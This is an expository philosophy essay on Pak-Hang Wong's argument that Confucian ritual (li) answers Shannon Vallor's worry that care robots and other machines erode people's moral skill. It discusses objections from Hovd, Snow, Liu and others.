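# Pak-Hang Wong on Confucian ritual and the loss of moral skill to machines

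## Vallor's argument that machines can erode moral skill

*Rituals and Machines* is an article by the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong, then at the University of Hamburg, about what happens to people's moral abilities when machines take over dealings that people used to have with one another. It appeared on 20 November 2019 in a special issue of the journal *Philosophies* on the ethics of technology. People now ask Alexa for music where they might once have asked a friend, and a chatbot for help where they would have asked a technician. Wong asks whether and how dealing with such machines changes their users' moral development, whereas much of the earlier debate concerned whether the machines are permissible, or good for the people they serve. He takes the problem from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who calls it moral deskilling, the loss or stunting of moral skill when technology removes the practices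 through which people acquire it. Wong's proposed remedy is Confucian ritual.

Vallor works in virtue ethics, a tradition with roots in Aristotle and Confucius that puts character at the centre of morality. A virtue is a settled trait of character, such as honesty or compassion, that reliably leads a person to act well for the right reasons. Moral skill is the practised ability to notice what a situation requires and to do it well. Suppose a friend shows you a weak job application the evening before the deadline and asks whether it is any good. Moral skill here means seeing that the friend is frightened but wants to know, and that two bad paragraphs can still be fixed tonight but the thin work history cannot, and then finding words that get the paragraphs rewritten. Practical wisdom, Aristotle's *phronesis*, is the judgment that fits good intentions to particular situations. You use it to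 decide how candid to be with your friend that evening, and you would decide differently a month before the deadline. Vallor (2013) also uses honesty as an example in *The Future of Military Virtue*, writing that an honest person has learned whom to tell the truth, when and where, in what way and to what extent.

### From the factory to morals

The word "deskilling" comes from the sociology of work, especially Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Braverman described how "scientific management" changed skilled trades in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Managers split a craft into small tasks, much of the craftsman's knowledge went into machines and procedures, and the remaining workers needed less skill and were easier to replace. As the philosopher Sigurd Hovd points out in *Tools of war and virtue* (2023), Braverman held that the total knowledge in the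 factory had grown, but that it now belonged to managers and engineers, while workers lost control over their own work.

Vallor separates two harms in this history. Workers lose income and power, which is the harm sociologists usually discuss. The other harm is the loss of skills that were worth having for their own sake. Many people mourn the decline of handicraft even where the factory's product is just as good, because they value the human ability to make beautiful and useful things. Vallor argues that moral skills have this kind of value to a far greater degree. So losing them would still be harmful even if a machine chose as well as a person, or better.

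Vallor knows that scholars had come to use the idea of deskilling less, because computers seemed to raise workers' skill about as often as they lowered it. She also knows that talk of technology spoiling morals recalls the 1920s worry that the telephone would leave people isolated and unfit for company. Another difficulty with the analogy is that many crafts have died out without much harm to anyone. The philosopher Avigail Ferdman offers a way round this in *AI deskilling is a structural problem* (2025). She argues that losing basket-weaving or even coding may be harmless if it frees people to learn something else. Losing the core capacities to know, to create, to form relationships and to exert one's will is different, because exercising them is part of a good human life. Moral skill seems to belong with these capacities.

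### The argument in four steps

Vallor developed the argument in the 2013 paper, which deals with soldiers, and in a 2015 article in *Philosophy & Technology* that extends it to social media and care. It comes to this:

1. Nobody can have a virtue without the moral skill that goes with it.
2. People acquire moral skill only through repeated practice under the right conditions.
3. Machines can take that practice away, or make it seem not worth the trouble.
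4. So machines can put virtue at risk.

The first step of the argument is that moral skill is necessary for virtue but not sufficient. Someone who doesn't know how to give bad news will fail the friend with the weak application, however warm their intentions. Someone else may judge perfectly what the evening calls for, yet speak up only to gain a favour or when in the mood. This person has the skill but not the virtue. Vallor relies here on Aristotle, for whom a virtuous agent must know what she is doing, choose it for its own sake and act from a firm character. Skill supplies only the knowledge. In the 2015 article, which Hovd quotes, she calls moral skill a "scaffold" on which virtue may or may not take hold. Hovd doubts that Aristotle's conditions show a separate layer of skills beneath the virtues, but he doesn't press the objection, because the argument works just as well if machines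 interfere directly with the habits that make up a virtue. Wong doesn't need virtues to be skills either. For him it is enough that people learn virtues in much the way they learn practical skills.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. In Hovd's summary, the right conditions include people to imitate, some basic motivation, and real situations that come up often enough to form a habit. Wong adds feedback, without which practice may only entrench mistakes. Vallor is sceptical of substitutes for real situations. Ethics textbooks do not make anyone act skilfully, and she thinks it "highly questionable" that a war game or simulator could have the richness and gravity of the real thing. By 2015 she was making the stronger claim that soldiers cannot acquire military virtues in a classroom or a simulator at all. She supports the second step with theories of expertise and the virtue tradition,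 but she has no measurements of people's moral skill before and after a machine arrived, so the step is plausible but open to challenge.

The third step covers two processes. A machine may do the task, so people lose the chance to practice. Or people may still have that chance, but the machine does so well that they stop admiring the human ability and have little reason to work at it. The second process could go on for a long time before anyone noticed.

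Vallor concludes only that machines *can* erode moral skill. Whether a given technology deskills anyone is, for her, "an empirical question that depends upon the particular context of use". Office computers took over filing and copying, and many clerks moved on to harder work. She thinks moral upskilling, a gain in moral skill with a machine's help, is possible in the same way. An AI system could point out the morally important features of a battlefield to soldiers, or show them how far their usual decisions match the restraint they profess, and leave the decision to them. She would allow full automation only where human judgment fails consistently and gravely.

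Vallor does not expect the better outcome to arrive on its own. Her later essay *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* warns that technical, political and economic conditions may break the historical pattern in which automation eventually opened new fields for human expertise. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) traces moral deskilling back to Vallor's papers and finds that the literature on it still consists mostly of conceptual work and narrative reviews rather than empirical studies.

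### Robot caregivers

The case that matters most for Wong is the robot caregiver, a machine that does some of the work of looking after ill, disabled or elderly people. When Vallor wrote about these robots in 2011, philosophers were mainly asking how they would affect patients, such as by deceiving them or treating them like children. Anco Peeters recounts in *Out of control*, a handbook chapter on the design of care robots, that Vallor called this debate dangerously one-sided because it left out what caring does for the human caregiver.

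Vallor emphasises two virtues, reciprocity and empathy. Reciprocity is a sense of the right balance between giving and taking. People learn from looking after others that they may one day need care themselves. Empathy is the capacity to feel with another person. Vallor thinks it is fragile, because apathy or the wish to protect oneself from someone else's pain can destroy it. A carer has to practise staying open to a patient's distress without being overwhelmed by it, for instance during a painful but necessary treatment.

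In Wong's summary, the 2015 article connects this to skill. To care well, a nurse must know what a patient needs and also handle the patient in a way that gives comfort. Giving comfort takes skill in conversation, touch and empathy, which comes only from experience with patients. If patients like a robot as much as a human carer, people come to value human care less, and the robot takes over the hours at the bedside in which they used to learn it. This can happen even if the robot does its job well. A clumsy robot would threaten moral skill less, because families and nurses would have to keep stepping in.

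Vallor welcomes care robots for narrow tasks that overburden carers physically or mentally, such as lifting a patient whom the carer could not lift alone. This relief leaves carers with more strength for the parts of care they learn from, and an exhausted carer is probably not learning much empathy. Her gravest warning, which Peeters quotes, is that if robots take a central role before people have had enough opportunity to cultivate empathy and reciprocity, the effect on character and society "could be quite devastating". A son who has never looked after anyone and buys a robot for his father has not had that opportunity, unlike an experienced nurse who hands over some of the work.

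Burdens are harder to separate from lessons than the lifting example suggests. Helping someone out of bed strains the back, but it also involves touch and talk, which are part of the practice Vallor wants to protect. A hospital could use the time a robot saves for conversation with patients, or it could cut staff. We cannot predict from her argument which will happen, but field studies of care robots might help us find out.

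### Weapons and divided attention

Vallor applies the same argument to the harder case of autonomous weapons. She grants, for the sake of argument, that robots may one day choose targets more justly than soldiers do. Armies might still keep a person "on the loop" with the power to veto an attack, but some systems allow only a fraction of a second for the veto, and she expected one operator to supervise dozens or even hundreds of machines. The supervisor needs experience making such decisions to overrule them well, and nobody in an automated force would get that experience.

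The third example in the 2015 article is media multitasking, in which no machine takes over a task. Wong quotes Vallor's claim that "knowing when to pay attention" is critical to forming a virtuous character. A person who reads messages while a friend is talking still has the conversation, but practises attention badly.

### Hovd's objections

Hovd, who works at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, accepts that moral deskilling is a useful idea but thinks Vallor looks for it in the wrong place. His first objection is that moral skill carries over from one setting to another. If military courage is one kind of courage, then a moderately decent person arrives in the army with a good deal of it and has to learn how to apply it there. Vallor's fear makes sense, he argues, only if military virtue is entirely distinct from other virtue and people can learn it only in war. That view would have the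 odd implication that civilians could never be fit to oversee an army, and that hardly any soldier could become virtuous either, since the average modern soldier sees little combat.

Hovd tests the point on a case that Vallor admires. On 16 March 1968, in the My Lai massacre, American soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people in the Vietnamese village of Son My. Hugh Thompson, the pilot of an observation helicopter, realised what was happening and landed between the fleeing villagers and the advancing troops. Hovd asks where Thompson's courage came from. Thompson had been a boy scout and an active Episcopalian, and grew up in Georgia in a family that prized integrity and denounced the racism around it. Much of what he needed may have been in place before he joined the military. Adam Poulsen, in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), had made the broader objection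 that people will go on needing their moral reasoning for as long as they deal with other people.

Vallor would have to weaken the claim that only war can teach military virtue, since Thompson's life is evidence against it. But her argument doesn't need a claim that strong. She says that compassion and courage require very different things in battle and in civilian life, so a general disposition might carry over from one to the other while the skill of applying it still needs practice in each. Thompson had both the upbringing and the military experience, and his story doesn't show which of them explains how he acted.

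Carry-over also depends on people having other places to develop moral skill. Hovd's explanation of Thompson relies on family, church and scouting, where people deal with each other. If machines entered only the army, those sources would stay intact. But Wong extends Vallor's argument to friendship, play and asking for help, where the objection is much less reassuring. Poulsen's version has a different gap. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes a machine that always takes over the same type of task, so that one narrow skill withers while its owner still exercises judgment everywhere else. The paper offers no sure way to prevent this, partly because the system that saves the most effort is often the one people have good reason to use first.

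The second objection goes back to Braverman, who saw deskilling as a change in who controlled the work. Hovd thinks that moral deskilling, too, is more likely to begin in institutions than in individual minds. He compares it to a change in the rules of basketball that makes a player's skill less useful for winning, though the player hasn't changed. Drones did something like this to the American military. They made air strikes cheaper and less politically risky, so the military could carry out far more of them. Officials defended the strikes by saying that the technology itself did not violate the laws of war. Hovd replies that this defense ignores scale, including the effect on civilians of living under armed aircraft day after day. The officers need not have lost any virtue, but their institution had acquired powers that their moral habits did not fit. Hovd expects the problem to appear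 among commanders sooner than among operators.

This adds to Vallor's account but refutes less of it than it seems to. Vallor had already conceded in 2013 that an army can deskill its members without any new machine, by training them to follow legal templates and decision trees instead of reasoning morally. Her claim was that automation may make such defects much worse. She and Hovd disagree about whether professionals themselves need to keep moral knowledge. Hovd considers it largely unproblematic if that knowledge moves into the design of technology and institutions, as long as the institution still serves the common good. Vallor can reply in two ways. First, she writes that rules of engagement do not apply themselves and will not prevent disaster if nobody can apply them in a morally expert way. Second, if moral skill is valuable in itself, its disappearance from individuals is a loss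 even where the institution works perfectly. The first reply seems to me the safer one because it doesn't depend on a theory of value. Even someone who cares only about results has to ask who will notice when the rules no longer fit.

Ferdman accepts Hovd's emphasis on surroundings while keeping Vallor's emphasis on habit. People develop their capacities slowly, with others, and by learning from those who already value these capacities, so an environment that offers few occasions for this will hold back even people who mean well. She argues that it is unrealistic to expect individuals to resist by willpower. Wong had similarly objected in 2019 that Vallor's view treats moral deskilling too much as an individual's problem, and he traced this to her account of how people learn to be good.

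## Wong's case for the Confucian account of learning virtue

Wong accepts that technology should leave people the opportunity to acquire moral skill, but in *Rituals and Machines* he calls Vallor's account of how people acquire it "underexplored". Philosophers disagree about how people learn to be good, and what a hospital should protect when it buys a robot depends on who is right. If nurses learn patience simply by trying to be good nurses, the hospital should protect the job. If they learn it as a violinist learns the violin, they need hours of practice and someone to correct them. If they absorb it from the customs of the people around them, extra practice may do little once those customs are gone.

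The complaint is fair to Vallor's 2015 article, which Wong discusses, but less fair to her 2016 book, *Technology and the Virtues*. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book compares Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist ethics and finds seven shared elements of moral self-cultivation, including habituation, self-examination and an understanding of one's relationships. Wong does cite the book in *Why Confucianism Matters in Ethics of Technology*, a companion chapter for a handbook that Vallor edited. His complaint there is narrower. He writes that Vallor brought Confucian values into the ethics of technology but paid too little attention to ritual, and he says the same of his own earlier work.

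Wong takes the rival accounts of learning from the philosopher Nancy Snow, who distinguished three "paradigms" in a 2016 chapter on habit: folk, skill-and-expertise, and Confucian.

### Virtue as a by-product

On the folk paradigm, people acquire virtues without aiming to, by filling roles and pursuing goals that require those virtues. Someone who wants to be a good teacher has to prepare classes conscientiously and grade fairly, and after enough years of this becomes conscientious and fair. Snow (2016), in *From 'Ordinary' Virtue to Aristotelian Virtue*, describes a young father called Sam who becomes patient without noticing it, by teaching his son to eat and walk and answering endless "why" questions. His patience carries over from mealtimes to the playground and homework, and perhaps to other people's children and difficult tasks generally.

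Wong argues that if robot carers became more efficient and more welcome than human ones, good human carers would be redundant. Nobody would then have a reason to try to become a good carer, or to keep acting with the patience and gentleness of one. Snow agrees that this is a weak point, writing that if patience stopped serving Sam's goals, he "would have reason to abandon it".

A defender of the folk paradigm could answer that the role of carer is worth having for its own sake. Wong allows that this may be plausible, but he thinks that if the robot does the work better and patients prefer it, rejecting it for this reason looks Luddite and ad hoc. Besides, the aim was to save people's skills and virtues, and the role matters only as a way of doing that.

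Snow suggests a better answer. Sam may begin by finding patience useful. Later, perhaps after his wife or a friend remarks on how he has changed, he sees it as part of what makes his life good. Eventually, even when patience fails with the child, he thinks trying it was better than succeeding by being brusque. By then he values patience for itself. A nurse who had come that far would not stop being patient because a robot got better results. Snow offers this path as a hypothesis for psychologists to test, and it starts with having a role. A trainee who never looks after patients won't even reach the stage of finding patience useful. So Wong's objection still holds for newcomers, and a profession that cannot teach them a virtue will lose it when the older members retire.

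The objection is also stronger for some roles than for others. Hospitals employ carers largely for the results, so a machine with better results can make them redundant. But fatherhood is not a means of getting a child fed, so if a robot fed Sam's son with endless patience, Sam would still be the boy's father and want to be a good one.

A more general difficulty is that Snow describes how people do become virtuous, whereas Wong asks which of these ways offers an answer to moral deskilling. If most people learn patience as Sam did, it is worrying that robots can interrupt this learning, but it isn't evidence that people learn in some other way. All three paradigms may also be true at once. In Snow's paper, soldiers deliberately train for courage, monks cultivate piety through ritual and prayer, and Sam becomes patient without trying. Wong's objections therefore show at most that ritual is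 a better thing to protect, not that people learn virtue mainly through it.

### Virtue as expertise

On the skill-and-expertise paradigm, people acquire virtues the way they acquire practical skills, through deliberate and intelligent practice. Snow bases this paradigm on the work of the philosopher Julia Annas, who holds that copying is not enough and that the learner must also want to improve and come to understand what she is doing. An expert chess player can tell a novice why she moved the bishop, and a caring nurse can tell a trainee what counts as care and why.

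If a robot outperforms the nurses, trainees lose their chance to practise, and Wong adds that people may eventually give up the concepts of the virtues they no longer exercise. He thinks this paradigm explains the harm well. People ought to aim at virtue because it belongs to a flourishing life, so they still have a reason to practise after the robot has made their labour unnecessary. Neither the robot's efficiency nor the pleasure it gives can make up for the loss. The remedy is to design and use machines so that people keep their opportunities to practise.

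Wong takes this to be Vallor's view of learning. He reads her as holding what the philosopher Matt Stichter calls the strong form of the skill model, according to which virtues are skills. He concedes that her argument needs only the less controversial moderate form, according to which virtues and skills have a similar structure.

In *The Role of Motivation and Wisdom in Virtues as Skills*, Stichter addresses a common objection to the model, that we judge virtuous people by their motives but skilled people only by their performance. He replies that, according to psychological research on expertise, motivation is key to reaching and keeping a high level of skill. If he is right, the problem Wong found in the folk paradigm arises here too, in a milder form. A trainee may still have a good reason to learn how to comfort patients when a robot does it better, but she may not want to spend years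 learning it.

Wong's own objection is that explaining virtue by conscious effort blames individuals too much. If people become virtuous this way, he argues, each of them is responsible for choosing the right technology and using it in the right way, and anyone who loses moral skill seems to have chosen badly. This assumes "hyper-rational" people who always know what is best for them and are free to act on it. Shifting the responsibility to designers does not help, because they are not free to reshape human practices as they like either. For example, a nurse whose hospital has put robots on the ward probably had no say in the decision, and the engineer who built them had to work within someone else's budget.

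### How individualistic is Vallor?

That description of the nurse is convincing, but the skill-and-expertise paradigm doesn't require blaming her. A child has to practise the piano herself, but if the school sells the piano, nobody thinks it is her fault that she can't play. Learning can depend on the learner's effort while other people are responsible for giving her the chance to learn.

The charge fits Vallor's writing poorly. In *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011) she traced the development of care robots to demographic, economic, cultural and institutional pressures. In 2015 she warned that market and cultural forces were not then pushing technology towards its better possibilities, and that active intervention might be necessary. Her paper on soldiers is about a whole profession, whose learners depend on guides and experts. She expects little improvement until military leaders, educators,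 officers and designers "jointly acknowledge" that the armed forces must preserve a way for people to develop moral skill. Wong could reply that she still ends by appealing to decision-makers. But she gives them a shared responsibility, and most of her account is compatible with Hovd's argument that deskilling begins in institutions.

Wong says in a note that Vallor and the Confucians still differ in why they value moral skill. Vallor values it as part of human agency, while Confucians value it as part of the rituals that make up a community's moral life. If the last person in a village who knows how to sit with the dying grows old and nobody replaces her, on Vallor's view the others lack an ability worth having. A Confucian would add that the village has lost one of the forms in which its members recognise care. But the two views are closer than Wong suggests, even on this point. Vallor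 describes the ideal of military virtue as a kind of contract between soldiers and the wider community, which allows civilians to welcome returning soldiers as people who fought with moral purpose. She contrasts the parades for American veterans of the Second World War with the indifference and hostility that met those who came back from Vietnam.

Sta. Maria (2025), in *Confucian Philosophy for the Digital Good Life*, also makes the charge of individualism, but against the main theories of well-being, which define a good life by pleasure, satisfied desires or a list of goods. These theories all treat well-being as a matter of how an individual's life goes, and Sta. Maria argues that this is a serious gap when digital technology ties people's lives together so closely. The charge fits these theories better than it fits Vallor's account, which includes guides, experts and whole professions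 from the start.

### What li is

On the Confucian paradigm, people acquire virtue through what Snow calls "structured immersion into a way of life". This way of life has central values, such as benevolence (*ren*) and righteousness (*yi*), and rituals that express them. Learners bring their visible conduct into line with a standard their community shares, so other people always help judge how well they are doing.

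The standard is *li*, which translators render as "ritual", "rites" or "etiquette". It covers sacrifices, burials and mourning, but also clothes, posture and how to greet someone. One passage of the *Analects*, the collection of Confucius's sayings and conduct, describes how he received a guest for his lord. His face became alert and serious and he quickened his steps. He saluted the attendants on either side with clasped hands, and his robes stayed in order front and back. When the guest had left, he always reported that the guest was no longer looking back. In another passage, he would not sit down unless his mat was straight.

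To explain what a straight mat has to do with morality, Wong cites the philosopher Joel Kupperman, who complained that academic ethics concentrates on rare, dramatic decisions and treats the rest of life as if people may do as they like. Confucians care about the rest of life, and about how people act as well as what they do. In the *Analects*, Confucius objects to calling a son filial merely because he feeds his parents. People feed their dogs and horses too, he says, and he asks, "If you are not respectful, wherein lies the difference?"

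*Li* depends on roles. Confucians hold that people are born into a web of family and social relationships and become full persons by fulfilling the responsibilities of those relationships, especially family ones. *Li* prescribes what each responsibility involves, including the feelings that go with it. A philosopher who starts from duties might tell you to care for the elderly out of respect for their autonomy, and a consequentialist, for the good results. Neither principle specifies how to enter the room, who should speak first or whether to ask if your grandmother needs help. Wong takes an example from Kelly Epley, who writes on Confucianism and care, to show why such details matter. In one community people who need help ask for it outright, and in another they expect others to notice. A kind visitor from the first may fail to help someone from the second because the visitor doesn't realize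 help is needed.

This is how Wong can answer the objection that a robot could be better at giving care. A robot may wash an old man more gently than his daughter does, and he may even prefer it, but as his daughter she still owes him care in the forms that their community recognises. Wong adds that rituals give actions their meaning, so people who neglect the rituals of care will lose the meaning of care along with the practice.

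The answer is close to a defence that Wong rejected when discussing the folk paradigm. He called it ad hoc to defend a role for its own sake against a better machine, yet in this answer the daughter is still bound by her role however good the machine is. Confucians have an independent reason for saying so, which is their account of what a person is. But someone who doesn't share that account could keep the folk paradigm and say that some roles, such as Sam's, matter in themselves. The answer is also strongest for families, and it is less clear what a hired carer owes a patient who would rather have the machine.

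Wong argues that nobody can follow the instructions in the *Analects* by rote, even though their detail makes them look rigid. What *li* requires depends on the other person, your relationship to them and the situation, and no text can list every combination. You might know how people in your town offer condolences and still have to work out what to say to a neighbour whose late husband treated her badly. Performing *li* well therefore takes improvisation, and Confucians allow people to depart from it for good reasons. Wong thinks that unreflective performance would make the whole idea absurd, because it would leave no room for moral agency and no way to amend the rituals.

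### How ritual is supposed to form character

Wong's explanation begins with Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BC who thought that people are naturally inclined to selfishness. Ritual, Xunzi wrote, "cuts off what is too long and extends what is too short". It restrains excessive desires and strengthens moral feelings that are too weak. For example, if custom fixes how people mourn and for how long, someone overwhelmed by grief has a set day to return to ordinary life, and someone who hardly feels the loss still has to spend time mourning. Through many such occasions, people get used to responding fittingly, and this disposes them to act well.

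Wong argues that learning *li* has to involve the body. He compares it to tennis, where you can know the rules and tactics and still be unable to play. Kupperman's example is saying "thank you". Most adults do it with ease, but a child may be too excited by a gift to remember, or may mumble the words after a parent's reminder. With enough repetition, the child says it without effort. Confucians call this effortless, spontaneous way of acting *wuwei*. Wong considers it very important because most everyday moral encounters are over before anyone has reflected on them, and situations influence people without their noticing. Vallor would agree about the goal, since she too describes the morally expert person as someone who sees what to do without laborious calculation.

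Wong also uses the work of the historian of China Michael Puett, whose *Ritual and Ritual Obligations* (2015) draws on the *Book of Rites*, a classic Confucian text. He credits Puett with the idea that ritual creates an "as if" space, in which participants re-enact an important event, feel something of what it involves and learn to moderate their response. *Ritual and Its Consequences* (2008), by Seligman, Weller and colleagues including Puett, describes the world of ritual as "subjunctive", one possible alternative to the world as it is. Puett gives an everyday example in *Why Do People Perform Ritual?*. Two acquaintances, each full of the day's worries, meet and ask how the other is, and both say "pretty good". For a moment they stop repeating their usual patterns and behave like different people, and Puett says that this break is what matters.

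This is hard to reconcile with *wuwei*. If ritual works by making good responses automatic, people should perform it until they no longer notice it, but a greeting that nobody notices cannot interrupt what is automatic. Perhaps many small interruptions add up to a new habit, but Wong presents the two ideas side by side and does not say so. Specialists have not settled the matter either. Colin Lewis observes that most readers take Xunzi's programme of education to be a matter of habituation, although it is less clear what the study and practice do for a learner's moral development.

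The "as if" space also bears on Vallor's doubts about simulators because, if Puett is right, people can train their feelings in a setting they all know to be partly make-believe. But people in a ritual, like the two acquaintances, practise with other real people, while a soldier in a simulator may not.

Wong takes a more general account of what ritual does from David Solomon's *Cultural and Philosophical Resistance to Ritual in Contemporary Culture* (2012). Solomon rejects the modern idea that people make their lives their own by staying out of rituals. He argues that rituals make more actions possible. Nobody can hit a home run without the game of baseball, and presumably nobody could graduate without some kind of graduation. Rituals also make important actions easier by settling how to do them, which is why greeting people is harder in a country with unfamiliar manners. Finally, they instil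 moral attitudes and virtues. Only this last claim is about character, since the other two could be true of a society whose members are polite but not virtuous.

Wong acknowledges that the Confucian paradigm assumes a strong correlation between outward behaviour and inner virtue. But a confidence trickster can have beautiful manners, and a bored official can perform a funeral without thinking of the dead. Confucius would say that both perform *li* badly, because *li* requires respect as well as bowing. This explains what counts as good performance, but it doesn't show that performing *li* makes people respectful. Wong supports that causal claim with classical texts and philosophers' readings of them, not with studies of people who took up a ritual.

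Others worry that such an account leaves too little room for the individual mind. Critics made this objection to Herbert Fingarette, an influential interpreter of the *Analects* who wrote of the "magical power" of ritual. Chan (2026), in *Confucius, Ritual, and Shared Moral Agency*, defends Fingarette's main insight and argues that people can reflect, form intentions and make choices within shared ritual life. The neighbour offering condolences, for example, follows a custom but still has to choose her words.

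Scholars also dispute what kind of ethics Confucianism is. Some read it as a role ethics, in which a person's relationships and roles come first, and others as a virtue ethics, in which virtues such as benevolence come first. Wong adopts the role-ethics reading but doesn't try to settle the dispute, because *li* is a source of moral guidance on both readings, which is enough to support his claim that people should look to ritual when they learn how to act. The choice does affect how much he disagrees with Vallor. If virtues come first, *li* is above all a way of acquiring them, and he and Vallor are both virtue ethicists who disagree mostly about method. If roles come first, the daughter's duty to her father doesn't depend on how caring for him would affect her character.

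## Wong's proposal to fit machines into ritual, and the objections to it

If people learn virtue through ritual, a machine can do moral harm by disturbing a ritual, even if nobody makes a bad choice. In *Rituals and Machines*, Wong therefore redescribes moral deskilling as a breakdown of *li*, in which a new technology changes a practice and people begin to neglect the rituals that belonged to it.

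In a hypothetical nursing home, the carers knock, greet each resident by title and ask how the night went before washing them. Then the home buys a washing robot. The older carers keep up the greeting for a while, but new staff take it for chat that delays the washing. On Vallor's account, the new staff have missed some valuable practice. Wong would add that they no longer see what the greeting was for. Even if an older carer still did it beautifully, few colleagues would recognise it as care. Wong describes no actual ward where this has happened, so his account of how meaning disappears is a prediction.

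### Liu's rules for robots

To turn this diagnosis into guidance for designers, Wong borrows from JeeLoo Liu, a philosopher at California State University, Fullerton, who has written moral rules for future robots that can make moral judgments. He uses three, each of which Liu derives from a Confucian virtue:

1. From loyalty (*zhong*): a robot must first and foremost fulfil its assigned role.
2. From reciprocity (*shu*): a robot should not do to people what they would most dislike, if it has other options.
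3. From humanity (*ren*): a robot must help people who are trying to improve morally, unless this would break the first two rules, and must refuse to help with projects that would bring out the worst in them.

In *Confucian Robotic Ethics*, Liu (2023) uses "loyalty" to mean loyalty to a role, and aims to keep powerful machines to narrow tasks. On this view, a health-care robot should not judge whether a patient's life is worth keeping. A robot merely passing a runaway trolley should not divert it to save five people if that would kill one, but a robot driving the trolley should.

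The first rule doesn't settle which roles a robot may have. If a hospital assigned a robot the whole care of a dying man, the robot would be perfectly loyal if it did everything. Wong fills this gap with *li*. A community's rituals show which parts of care belong to particular people because of their relationship to the patient, and nobody should assign those parts to a machine. The third rule also leaves open what moral improvement is, and Wong answers that performing ritual is one way to improve. Liu finds some support for this in the *Analects*, where Confucius tells his student Yan Hui that humanity means restraining oneself so that all one's conduct agrees with *li*.

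Suppose a robot looks after an old man who can't walk, in a town where daughters customarily bring their fathers afternoon tea and sit with them while they drink it. Under the first rule, the robot can lift him, turn him at night and count his pills, but it leaves the tea to his daughter. Under the third rule, it might dress him and sit him up before she arrives at four, then leave the room. Wong expects the two rules to prevent deskilling because the robot doesn't take over the family's responsibilities and only makes their rituals easier to perform.

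Liu wrote the rules to guide the machine's own reasoning, and says that machine ethics applies to artificial agents, not to their designers. Wong in effect applies them to people, because the decision that matters most to him is which role to assign the machine, and the manufacturer, the hospital or the family makes it. It is sensible to give them that responsibility. The robot's moral judgment then contributes little, because a family that used a simple ceiling hoist with the same restraint would follow Wong's advice equally well.

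The ranking of the rules causes more trouble. If the daughter doesn't come, the robot may not hold back her father's tea to protect the ritual, because the second rule forbids leaving him thirsty when it could pour the tea itself. The robot would be right to do her part on the days when the ritual had lapsed, but nothing in the rules would get her to come back.

### The phone that shouts back

Wong also wants some machines to take an active part in people's moral education. His example comes from the designer Kristina Niedderer, who studies objects that interrupt a habit so that people notice how they affect others. One such object is a public bench that Nina Farkache of Droog Design made in 2001. Its seats float on glass marbles, so strangers who sit down at opposite ends can slide closer. In *Mediating Mindful Social Interactions through Design*, Niedderer (2014) also imagines a mobile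 phone that "shouts back" at someone who talks too loudly in public. The interruption makes the user aware of his voice, and its form directs his attention to the people around him. Wong imagines technology that draws people's attention in this way to the rituals a situation calls for.

The phone is an odd example for Wong, because Niedderer attributes loud calls to a lack of settled customs. People have old rituals for joining a conversation, but in 2014 the rules for mobile phones were only beginning to emerge, often from signs in quiet railway coaches and announcements before concerts. A designer who decided how loud a call could be would be helping to create a new ritual.

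A phone that yelled at its owner on a train would also fail several requirements in Liu's 2023 version of the rules. That version has seven rules, and two of the additions require a robot to be humble in its speech and demeanour and respectful to the person it is dealing with. Liu also specifies that a robot helps with moral improvement only at someone's explicit request and does not decide for itself what is good for a person. Niedderer mentions a quieter possibility, changing how the phone transmits the voice, and an owner who switched on that function would have asked for the help. Niedderer calls the framework behind these ideas speculative, so we can't tell from it whether the phone would make people more considerate or only annoy them.

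*Images, Moral Feelings, and Rites* (2025), an article in the philosophy journal *Dao*, revives three ideas from early Confucianism to develop a Confucian view of technology. Two of these are that things can evoke moral feelings and that people can embed rites in the artefacts they make (*cang li yu qi*). A heavy cup with two handles illustrates the second idea because it is hard to pass to a guest carelessly. Such an object trains people's movements without rebuking them, which suits Wong's interest in effortless good conduct better than a phone that startles people.

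### Is this Vallor's proposal again?

Wong considers the objection that he has only restated Vallor. Vallor wants technology not to interfere with people's opportunities to acquire moral skill, while Wong wants it not to interfere with the performance of *li*, which includes exercising moral skill. Both would welcome the lifting robot and reject one that took the carer's place at the bedside.

Wong replies that he wants to protect more than opportunities to practise. Skills also have value and meaning as parts of rituals, and a machine can remove that value and meaning by changing the activity. Designers therefore have to find out which rituals matter in a particular place and how people perform them, which Vallor's standard doesn't require.

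An invented case shows whether this makes a practical difference. A widow can no longer hold a spoon. Every evening her son and his family eat at her table, and he feeds her between his own mouthfuls. Then they buy a feeding robot, which never spills and works whenever she is hungry. The son begins to volunteer at a hospice, where he feeds dying patients and an experienced nurse corrects him. The family dinners stop within a few months.

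By Vallor's standard, as Wong states it, the son has lost nothing. He has practice, feedback and more varied patients than before, and he may be getting better at care. Wong's reply succeeds to the extent that it explains what has gone wrong and suggests a remedy that Vallor's standard gives no particular reason to look for. The family has lost a ritual in which its members showed what they were to one another, and the hospice cannot replace it because the son is there as a volunteer, not as family. To remedy this, the family could put the robot at the table and run it at dinner time.

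But Vallor could add that the grandchildren have lost a place to learn care and have no hospice to learn it in instead. She also thinks that compassion requires different things in different settings, so she could doubt that feeding strangers keeps up the skill of feeding your own mother. To set these points aside, suppose the grandchildren are grown up and the son is as good with his mother as he ever was. The end of the dinners still seems a loss, but one could explain why without appealing to *li*, since the old woman eats alone and sees less of her family.

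Suppose the family still visits every evening, but comes after dinner to play cards with her. She has company, her son still has his skill, and only the shared meal is gone. If playing cards is just as good, loneliness was the whole problem and *li* added nothing to the explanation. Otherwise, Wong needs to explain what the meal did that the cards can't. He might say that the family has replaced one ritual with another, but he gives no test for telling a replacement from a loss.

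### Can ritual keep up?

Without such a test, it is hard to answer the next objection, which Wong raises in his conclusion. Rituals are conservative and new technology can change life radically, so inherited rituals may offer no timely guidance or may no longer apply. Wong gives two answers. The first is that people can update rituals and have often done so, so the objection matters only if technology cuts the present off from tradition altogether. The second is that such a break would challenge other moral standards too. He calls these answers "far from satisfactory".

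The first is the better of the two, and a passage in the *Analects* could improve it. Confucius accepts that people now wear silk ceremonial caps where ritual calls for linen, because silk is more frugal. But he still bows before climbing the steps to the hall, although everyone else now bows at the top, because he finds the new way arrogant. He allows the change that keeps the attitude the ritual expresses and resists the one that doesn't. A family could ask whether a change to its card games keeps the attitude the games express. However, this requires people to agree on what the old ritual expressed, and they may find that out only after giving it up.

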